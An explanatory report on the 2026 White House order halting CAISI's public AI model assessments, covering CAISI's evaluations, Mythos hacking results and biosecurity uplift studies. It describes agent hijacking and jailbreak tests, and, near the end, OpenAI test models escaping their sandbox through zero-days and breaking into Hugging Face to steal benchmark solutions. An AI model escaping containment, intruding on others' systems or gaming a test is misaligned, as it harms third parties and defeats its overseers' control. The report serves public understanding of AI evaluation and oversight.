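# Why the White House stopped CAISI from publishing its AI model assessments

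## The June 2026 order and how it is known

In June 2026, Trump administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to stop publishing reports on the AI models it tests. CAISI is the federal government's main unit for testing advanced AI models. The instruction covered only public reports. CAISI would keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the newspaper story that broke the news.

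The reports are model assessments, which give the results of structured tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. CAISI focuses on frontier models, the most capable at a given time, and companies often let it test them before release. A published assessment gives outsiders information about a model from a source other than the company selling it.

The administration has not made the instruction public. Nearly everything known about it comes from one article in *The Wall Street Journal*, based on anonymous sources.

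### CAISI and the National Cyber Director

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and its relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic date from then. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST's list of the unit's news. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the change as the start of an era of "super intelligence". By early November the unit had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it was still CAISI when it received the June instruction.

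It is also small. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart has, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the unit's duties. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may endanger national security, above all in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems and helps to write guidelines. The list doesn't require it to publish its findings about any particular model. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 does include an instruction to publish, but it concerns Chinese models. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party,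 quotes it in a letter to Lutnick. It told CAISI to evaluate those models for censorship and party talking points and, "as appropriate", publish the results. Officials could therefore withhold reports on American models without contradicting either the list or that passage.

The National Cyber Director leads the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House office that advises the president on cybersecurity policy and coordinates it across agencies. ONCD's work already extended to AI in the spring of 2026, when it hosted two meetings with technology companies, cybersecurity companies and trade groups about security concerns over advanced models, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

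CAISI is in a different chain of command, under Commerce Secretary Lutnick. It is not known whether he or anyone else at Commerce was involved in the instruction.

### What the Journal reported

On June 9, 2026, Amrith Ramkumar of the *Journal* was the first to report that the White House had stopped CAISI from publishing its AI model assessments. His article, "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow", cited "multiple people familiar with the matter", according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). A week before the article appeared, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a secret process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations.

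According to Gizmodo, which gives the fullest retelling, officials including Cairncross directed CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration implemented the June executive order. The directive came amid growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Some officials believed that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

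Gizmodo uses both "pause" and "stop" for what CAISI was told to do about publishing, while Hsiao writes "stop". The difference matters because a pause while the order takes effect should end once the new processes are running. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) gave August 1 as the deadline for both the secret process and a voluntary testing arrangement with developers. That date passed without any announcement that CAISI's reports would resume.

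The other word is "amid", which places the directive alongside the worry about misuse without making the worry the reason for it. The *Journal*'s headline uses "as" in the same way. Gizmodo's retelling quotes no official, named or unnamed, arguing that CAISI's reports would help an attacker. The closest thing to a stated reason is a procedural one, that publication should wait until the executive order is in force. The two motives are compatible, since officials who feared misuse might well have wanted the new process in place before anyone released more findings. But that link is a reconstruction, and a reader who has seen only the headline could easily mistake it for something the White House said.

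White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the *Journal* that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", with many agencies contributing. She gave Axios a longer version, which lists stronger "cyber and national security" among the whole administration's goals. She did not mention CAISI's reports in either version, confirm or deny that anyone had stopped them, or give a security reason for stopping them. A Commerce Department spokesperson declined to answer Axios's questions about why the executive order gave CAISI no role.

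### The missing document

No written directive has come to light since then, and neither has a public explanation from Cairncross, although members of Congress have asked about the order. On June 26 Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's director of science and technology policy, "regarding reports" that CAISI had orders to cease publication. His footnote for those reports cites Ramkumar's article. Budd belongs to the president's party and was writing to the official the *Journal* had named, but he had no firmer source to cite than the newspaper. He supported the administration's effort to secure critical infrastructure, praised the National Security Agency's expertise, and asked that CAISI's research be published "to the extent possible".

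Khanna's letter followed on August 13. He asked Lutnick for the "specific justifications" for blocking CAISI's assessments and for several other actions at the unit, and set a September 1 deadline for an answer. His evidence for the blocking was again press coverage, from the *Journal* and the newsletter Transformer. ABC News reported on November 8 that the White House had not answered specific questions about the unit that the Associated Press sent in the autumn. The White House instead sent a general statement about Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

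The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents on the administration's voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that ONCD then declined to produce key documents. The lawsuit concerns the arrangement with developers, and the withheld papers may have no bearing on CAISI's reports. But ONCD is Cairncross's office, and its refusal makes it less likely that a written instruction, if there ever was one, will become public soon.

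Gizmodo, Hsiao and Budd all rely on the *Journal*'s account, so their agreement doesn't corroborate it. In its favor, Ramkumar had several sources, and Huston had an opportunity to dispute the story but did not. A related episode also lends it some support. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that, while the White House was working out the executive order, CAISI posted an announcement of new agreements to test models and was then told to take it down. That was a separate instruction about a different document, but it fits the same pattern of officials restricting what CAISI could make public. It seems very likely that CAISI received some instruction to hold back its reports, but the wording, exact scope and reasons for that instruction are much less certain.

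### Documented, reported and inferred

The evidence on the halt comes in three grades, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

A fact is documented when it rests on a text that a named person or agency has released, such as the June executive order, an assessment on NIST's website, Huston's statement, or the letters from Budd and Khanna. The text does not necessarily prove everything it mentions. Budd's letter is good proof that a senator asked Cairncross about a directive, but it does not prove that the directive exists, because Budd had read about it in the newspaper.

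Reports of the directive rest on what unnamed people told journalists, as do reports of Cairncross's part in it, its connection to the executive order, and the concern about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Reporting of this kind is often right, but outsiders cannot tell who the sources were or what they wanted. In June 2026 officials disagreed over who should test AI models, which gave people on either side a motive to talk.

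Any claim about the halt that goes beyond the documents and the reporting is an inference. This includes the claims that officials regarded CAISI's findings as dangerous in themselves and that they mainly wanted to move the work to another agency. Some inferences about the halt are strong, but the White House never stated them, and they should not be presented as if it had.

### Whether the halt still stands

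NIST's website shows that CAISI kept publishing after June, including some model assessments. The description ABC News carried on November 8, that the unit "has stopped publishing its research", is therefore too strong if taken literally.

The earliest of these is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report dated July 8. It covers an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model came out on June 16, a week after the *Journal*'s story, so CAISI can hardly have finished the report before the halt and released it late. NIST (2026) posted a summary on July 17. Six days later, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's list of CAISI news also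 has an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on August 14.

All three models are Chinese, but the reports compare them with American models, sometimes by name. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities to be similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was released in February. The Kimi K3 study included a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, in which Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the most cyber-capable American models reached step 28.5. Another test called for working exploits against flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe result, the ability to run code of its choice on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of 41 tasks. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the most they could do. Six weeks after the reported halt, a US government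 website was therefore carrying new figures on how well leading American models can hack, though it did not attribute the scores to individual models.

CAISI's other output since June is guidance on method for other testers, which includes no results for any particular model. It issued a document on preparing for incidents during the training and testing of AI systems. On November 24 it opened a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment through February 22, 2027. The draft covers how to measure "uplift", the extra ability that a person gains from using a model.

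Three explanations fit this record. The officials may have lifted the instruction in early July, they may have narrowed it, or it may never have covered Chinese models. No one in the government has said which, so any choice between them is an inference. The third is the best supported. CAISI published on a Chinese model within about six weeks of the *Journal*'s story, with no sign of a policy change in between, and publishing on Chinese models was one of its tasks under the Action Plan. If the officials had lifted the instruction altogether, CAISI would probably have published a report devoted to an American model by now, but NIST's list, as of early December, showed none from after June. That absence is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because CAISI's last assessment before the halt, published on May 1, was also of a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

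Budd seems to have understood the halt more broadly. His letter cites CAISI's public work on DeepSeek as a reason to let publication continue, which would be an odd argument if he thought such work was exempt. The reports on Chinese models may also cover less than they used to. Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in its latest evaluations of those models, though he too was relying on press reports. Such findings would not help a hacker, so fear of cyberattacks would not explain their absence. CAISI may simply have stopped running those tests.

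As of early December 2026, the halt still appears to be in effect for reports devoted to American frontier models. No official has announced its start or its end.

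## What CAISI published and what it already kept private

Before the June order, CAISI had published three model assessments, all of Chinese models, with American models included only for comparison. It had never made most of its testing public, so the halt withheld less from the public than some accounts imply.

### How many assessments were public

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement of May 5, 2026, reported that CAISI had "completed more than 40" evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Edwards (2026) repeated the figure correctly in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. A month later, The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) mistakenly described the more than 40 evaluations as "already published" and claimed they had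 served as a shared public baseline.

CAISI published three assessments in the year before the halt, covering a group of DeepSeek models in September 2025, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. It has published three more in the months since, on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. NIST's list of the unit's news also includes a test of an American model before its release, but the unit ran that test with its British counterpart during the Biden administration.

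The forty evaluations and the three published reports are not directly comparable. NIST did not explain what counts as one evaluation, or whether the forty include work from the Biden years, and a single report can cover several models. But even counting every model in the three reports' main results separately gives only about a dozen. All three reports covered models that were already out, so CAISI's work on unreleased models was private from the start.

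### The September 2025 report on DeepSeek

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes the first of the three, which had the widest scope. CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, or fixed sets of scored tasks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other federal agencies.

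The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. In scores that CAISI published that December for the same models, GPT-5 got 73.5% on Cybench, a cyber benchmark, and V3.1 got 40%, but they were less than one point apart on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge.

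CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini.

Two of the tests concerned security, and the first measured agent hijacking. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email, and an attacker can try to hijack it by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on American frontier models. In CAISI's simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login credentials. The second test measured jailbreaking, the use of special prompts to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. With a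 common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. Khanna later complained that CAISI's reports lacked this kind of finding.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science" and objected that there was no evidence of backdoors, spyware or data exfiltration. Lutnick's language invited that reading, but CAISI did not accuse DeepSeek of planting backdoors or spyware in its announcement of the results. The hijacking test measured how easily an outsider can take over an agent, and a model can do badly on it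 even if its developer meant no harm.

Two limitations are better reasons for caution. The announcement gives the 12-to-1 ratio without the underlying rates, and a large ratio can come from two small rates. The cost finding depends on a comparison with a single American model.

### The May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's last assessment before the halt was narrower. It covered capability and cost but gave no results for hijacking, jailbreaking or censorship. CAISI compared V4 Pro with three American models on nine benchmarks, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) gives these scores, in percent of tasks solved:

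| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71 | 32 | 46 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 81 | 73 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 41 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79 | no score | 63 | 46 |
| FrontierScience (expert-level science) | 79 | 74 | 72 | 74 |
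| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96 | 87 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 90 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 92 | 94 | 96 |

DeepSeek's score for the hacking challenges is an estimate from a subset of the tasks. GPT-5.4 mini has no score for abstract reasoning because of technical problems with the run.

CAISI's main finding was that V4 Pro lagged the American frontier by about eight months. It estimated this lag with a method from educational testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to all the results together, then put the abilities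 on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task.

On that scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Opus 4.6 999, V4 Pro 800 and GPT-5.4 mini 749. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. V4 Pro performed close to the level of GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. Its disagreement with CAISI comes largely from the choice of tests. V4 Pro was close to the best American model in mathematics and science but far behind on the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI wrote that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance, which is a good answer to any suspicion that it picked tests on which DeepSeek did badly.

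The eight-month lag still depends on CAISI's choice to weight its five domains equally, so that abstract reasoning, with one benchmark, counted as much as mathematics, with three. Giving more weight to mathematics and science would have shortened the lag. Outsiders also can't rerun all of the tests, because CAISI built PortBench itself and keeps it private. Private tasks are less likely to have leaked into a model's training data, which probably makes the scores more trustworthy, but readers have to rely on CAISI to report them accurately.

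CAISI compared V4 Pro's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found with similar ability and prices. On tasks that both models solved, V4 Pro was cheaper in five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. In 2025, CAISI had found DeepSeek more expensive. It published the opposite result seven months later, which counts against Hartford's view that its work is propaganda.

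### The other assessments

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* is a short report on what was then the most capable Chinese model. CAISI found the model only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It solved 50.5% of the tasks on CVE-Bench, another cyber benchmark, against 65.6% for GPT-5. In the censorship tests, it agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English.

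The reports from after the halt give more detail about hacking. CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment names three American models and gives their scores on ExploitBench, the test of exploits against Chrome's JavaScript software. Mythos Preview reached 57.2% of the possible milestones, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Opus 4.8 38.1%, while GLM-5.2 reached 21.4%. The *Journal* had named Mythos, an Anthropic model, in describing officials' worries about misuse.

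In the joint British and American study of Kimi K3, the model completed all 32 steps of the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI reported that four closed models already on the market had done so in earlier testing, and that the two most capable had succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. They cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders and contained a path deliberately built in for the attacker.

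### How the testing agreements worked

CAISI doesn't need permission to test a Chinese open-weight model. It downloaded GLM-5.2, for example, and ran it on its own cloud servers. But it needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased American model, or a released one without its usual safeguards. This difference in access probably explains much of the split between what CAISI published and what it kept private.

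AI companies cooperate with CAISI under voluntary agreements. In May, NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but CAISI was later told to take the announcement down. A spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were still in force with updated terms.

The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, including in classified environments. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers could measure what a model could do rather than how often it refused. Evaluators from other agencies could take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from across the government, gave regular feedback. CAISI could therefore already do secret work and share it with other agencies before the June executive order.

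NIST's announcement lists the agreements' purposes as sharing information, encouraging companies to improve their products voluntarily, and giving the government a clear view of AI capabilities and international competition. The list does not include informing the public. The announcement does not establish who could disclose the results, and it is unclear whether a developer could veto publication or had a right to see a report first.

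Companies already had some leverage, because a developer that disliked a published finding could stop supplying models and CAISI could not make it continue. Results from classified testing would presumably have needed clearance before publication. In March 2026, CAISI also partnered with OpenMined, a nonprofit, to develop ways of evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential, Edwards reports.

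Publication was still possible, since the unit had published a pre-deployment test in the Biden years. But there is no evidence that CAISI was about to publish another when the order came. The halt may have blocked reports that were nearly ready, or it may have formalized the confidentiality that the companies already expected.

### What outsiders learned about American models

CAISI's public reports included American models for comparison. They showed that GPT-5.5 scored 71% on the hacking challenges and Opus 4.6 scored 46%, in tests that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had run. Such results are useful to a company choosing a model, or to anyone trying to judge how fast hacking ability is growing.

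The security results were less informative. The 8% jailbreaking figure in the announcement of the 2025 DeepSeek report is for the American models as a group, so it doesn't show whether one company's safeguards were weaker than another's. The GLM-5.2 report gives separate safeguard results for the versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 available to customers.

Outsiders could not learn from these assessments whether CAISI had found a dangerous ability in an American model before its release, whether the developer had fixed the problem, or whether the developer had released the model against CAISI's advice. They depended mainly on the developer's own report, often called a system card, to learn how a particular model was tested before release, and the developer chooses what to include in it.

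CAISI's work on Chinese models gives some idea of what an outside check can add. One example is the dispute over V4 Pro's lag. Another is GLM-5.2, whose coding ability Z.ai placed roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 performed significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. None of CAISI's assessments compared an American company's claims about a new model with CAISI's own measurements in this way. Readers could compare a few scores themselves, but CAISI warned that its results on SWE-Bench Verified, for example, tend to be lower than other testers' because of differences in setup.

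### Scores, methods and specific weaknesses

The reports contain three kinds of content, which differ in how directly an attacker could use them.

Comparative scores are the least sensitive because an attacker can learn from them which model is best at a task, but not how to get the model to do it.

Descriptions of test methods reveal more. The GLM-5.2 report explains that testers gave each model a vulnerable version of Chrome's JavaScript software, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and asked it to build the most powerful exploit it could. For jailbreaking, they tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and kept the most effective. For hijacking, they used 31 public attacks and an automated system that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. Someone could imitate this approach, though the report does not reproduce the attacks.

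Findings about specific weaknesses are the most sensitive, though whether publishing them does real harm is a separate question. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 refused most cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose but never refused in ten exploit-building tasks where it worked as an agent. A would-be attacker could infer that it is better to leave out the malicious purpose and ask for the technical work. CAISI also noted that users who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals. An attacker with that option gains little from learning where the safeguards are weak, so the same finding would be more sensitive for a closed American model.

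Press accounts of the halt do not distinguish among these three kinds of content. Gizmodo describes a pause on public reports of model reviews, which on its face covers all three. But reports on Chinese models published since June have included all three, so any distinction officials made does not seem to be based on how sensitive the content is.

The halt did not stop guidance documents, which are a separate category. In March 2026, before the halt, NIST (2026) issued a CAISI report on how to monitor AI systems after release, based on three workshops and a literature review. The guidance on preparing for incidents and the NIST draft on measuring uplift came out after the halt.

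## The hacking and biological capabilities that alarmed officials

Mythos is the only model that Gizmodo names in its account of officials' worries. Anthropic announced it as Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, two months before the halt became public. Axios reported that spring that the White House was "scrambling to understand" how well the model could hack, and the national security community feared a major AI-enabled cyberattack. One source told Axios that plans for an AI security framework predated Mythos, so the concern was not entirely new.

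### What Mythos Preview could do

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone make it do things its owner never intended. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the program's developers do not yet know about, so they have had no time to fix it. An attacker also needs an exploit, which uses the flaw to gain access or cause damage. Finding flaws and building exploits are different skills, and the evidence that Mythos was a large advance is stronger for building exploits.

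The fullest account of the model is *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026). They put a program and its source code on an isolated system, asked the model in one paragraph to find a vulnerability, and left it to work. Many copies ran at once on different files, starting with those most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

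Mythos Preview found thousands of security flaws that it rated high or critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The whole search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000.

The ability to build exploits improved more sharply. Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 took control of none. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the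 evening and had a working one by morning. That may be the most troubling result for a government worried about misuse, because it suggests that far more people could mount a serious attack.

Anthropic has an interest in its model looking impressive, and outsiders could not check most of these claims. Anthropic withheld the details because developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws when the report came out. It published digital fingerprints of some findings, which will let it prove later that it had them. Security contractors it hired reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

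Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that the company's Firefox 150 browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. Earlier work with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 such fixes in Firefox 148. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* noted that the official advisory credited only three entries to Claude, and inferred that many of the 271 were probably minor.

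That guess was mostly wrong. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of the bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. But a high rating means only that ordinary use, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to test whether an attack would work, and an attacker would usually have to combine several flaws to get through Firefox's layers of defense. According to Mozilla's logs, the model also repeatedly tried one kind of escape and failed because Mozilla had already redesigned that part of the browser.

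The British government also tested the model. In UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the simulated 32-step network attack that the institute later used to test Kimi K3. The attack would take a human about 20 hours. The model finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version finished the same attack in six of ten attempts in May and became the first model to complete a second simulation.

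UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. The simulated networks had no active defenders and Mythos Preview was not penalized for setting off alarms, so UK AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

### Why Anthropic limited access

Defenders and attackers need the same skill because both start by looking for flaws, which defenders then fix and attackers exploit. Working exploits also help defenders by proving that a flaw is real and helping them decide what to fix first. Anthropic had not specifically trained Mythos Preview to hack. The ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, which suggests that other developers' models will gain it too as they get better at programming.

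Mozilla expects defenders to benefit more than attackers. Attackers used to gain by spending months on a flaw nobody else had found, and easier discovery erodes that advantage. Carlini and colleagues also expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, but warn that attackers could have the advantage during the transition. A defender has to find a flaw, fix it and get the update to every user, while an attacker needs only one system that is still exposed.

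Anthropic responded by giving defenders early access to Mythos Preview, arguing that similar capabilities would soon spread to less careful actors. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven partner organizations with early access, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It had no plans to release Mythos Preview to everyone and wanted better safeguards before making any model of that class widely available.

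By June, Anthropic considered the safeguards good enough. On June 9, the day the *Journal* reported the halt, it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners. Both use the same underlying model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 has classifiers, or automatic filters, that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to the less capable Opus 4.8. The classifiers activate in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Anthropic told Axios that it had set them conservatively, so they would also catch some legitimate work.

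The security of the public version therefore depends on those filters. ITPro reports that, according to Anthropic, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request, and found none. A June 12 government letter about export licenses soon interrupted access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic later restored it for a set of American organizations. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for three tiers of access, with fewer filters, to Anthropic's most capable models.

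### Whether the alarm was premature

Some security specialists thought the reaction to Mythos was overblown. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the AI research group Epoch AI, collects their arguments. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests, and its launch caused no catastrophe. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools the project had already used.

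Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, reported a related view that how people use a model may matter more than which model they choose. He pointed to Mozilla, which had found many unknown vulnerabilities with Opus 4.6 after building software to direct the model and test its findings.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some skeptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and several of the tests were too easy to separate the two. Most of the benchmarks measure the ability to build exploits, so the result is weaker evidence about the ability to find flaws. Serious vulnerabilities reported at 21 notable organizations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262%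 above it in May, but spending on the search for them also surged.

The skeptics thus had a good case about finding flaws but a poor one about building exploits, the step that turns a flaw into an attack, so their case should not have reassured officials much. There was also evidence that attackers wanted such tools. Uren describes a Google report from May on state-backed and criminal groups that bypass safeguards and cycle through free trials to get anonymous access to leading models at scale, though Google did not make clear how well this worked.

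### The Hugging Face break-in

About two weeks after news of the halt, leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

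OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of exploit-building (OpenAI, 2026). To measure their full ability, it had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking tasks and switched off the filters it uses in its products. The test environment had no direct internet access, only a connection to an internal service for installing software packages. The models found a zero-day in that service and used it to escape, then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access.

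The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions. Using stolen credentials and further zero-days, they found a way to run their own code on its servers and took the solutions from its production database. They carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's security team noticed the unusual activity, and Hugging Face's team detected it and stopped it on their own systems before the two companies made contact.

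This partly addresses UK AISI's caveat about simulated networks. Hugging Face is a working company with its own security staff, and the models got in without access to its source code, though they were caught. OpenAI concluded that the capabilities seen in tests carry over to real systems, and doubting this is much harder after July than it was in April.

The incident less clearly supports the fear reported in June, which was about people misusing models. No one told these models to attack Hugging Face, and they seem to have done it to cheat on a test. The break-in also does not show what an ordinary customer could get from a model with its safeguards on. It happened after the halt, so it cannot have been a reason for that decision.

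Speaking about AI security at the Black Hat conference in August, Cairncross said he wanted defenders to have the technology "as quickly and at scale as possible", but that there were "specific security concerns" (CyberScoop, *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI*, 2026). He did not name those concerns in the remarks CyberScoop quotes.

### The biological concern

The evidence on biological weapons is harder to interpret than the evidence on hacking. A hacking test can produce a result that a computer can verify, such as a crash or a captured file. Researchers can't responsibly have volunteers build a biological weapon, so studies use substitute tasks, and the results vary greatly depending on the task.

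Models do very well on written questions. METR (2026), an AI evaluation group, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Models also help novices with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. The group with AI was 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). It also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the participants were not getting the most out of them.

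The advantage largely disappeared in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a randomized trial in which 153 novices worked on tasks that together model the process of making a virus. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those with AI (about four people) and 6.6% of those with only the internet (about five). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

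So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Active Site, which ran the trial, reports a positive trend in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, with the AI group ahead on 16 of 17 more detailed measures. The models also dated from mid-2025, about a year before the halt. The trial provides little evidence about trained biologists, who might be able to do much more with the same help.

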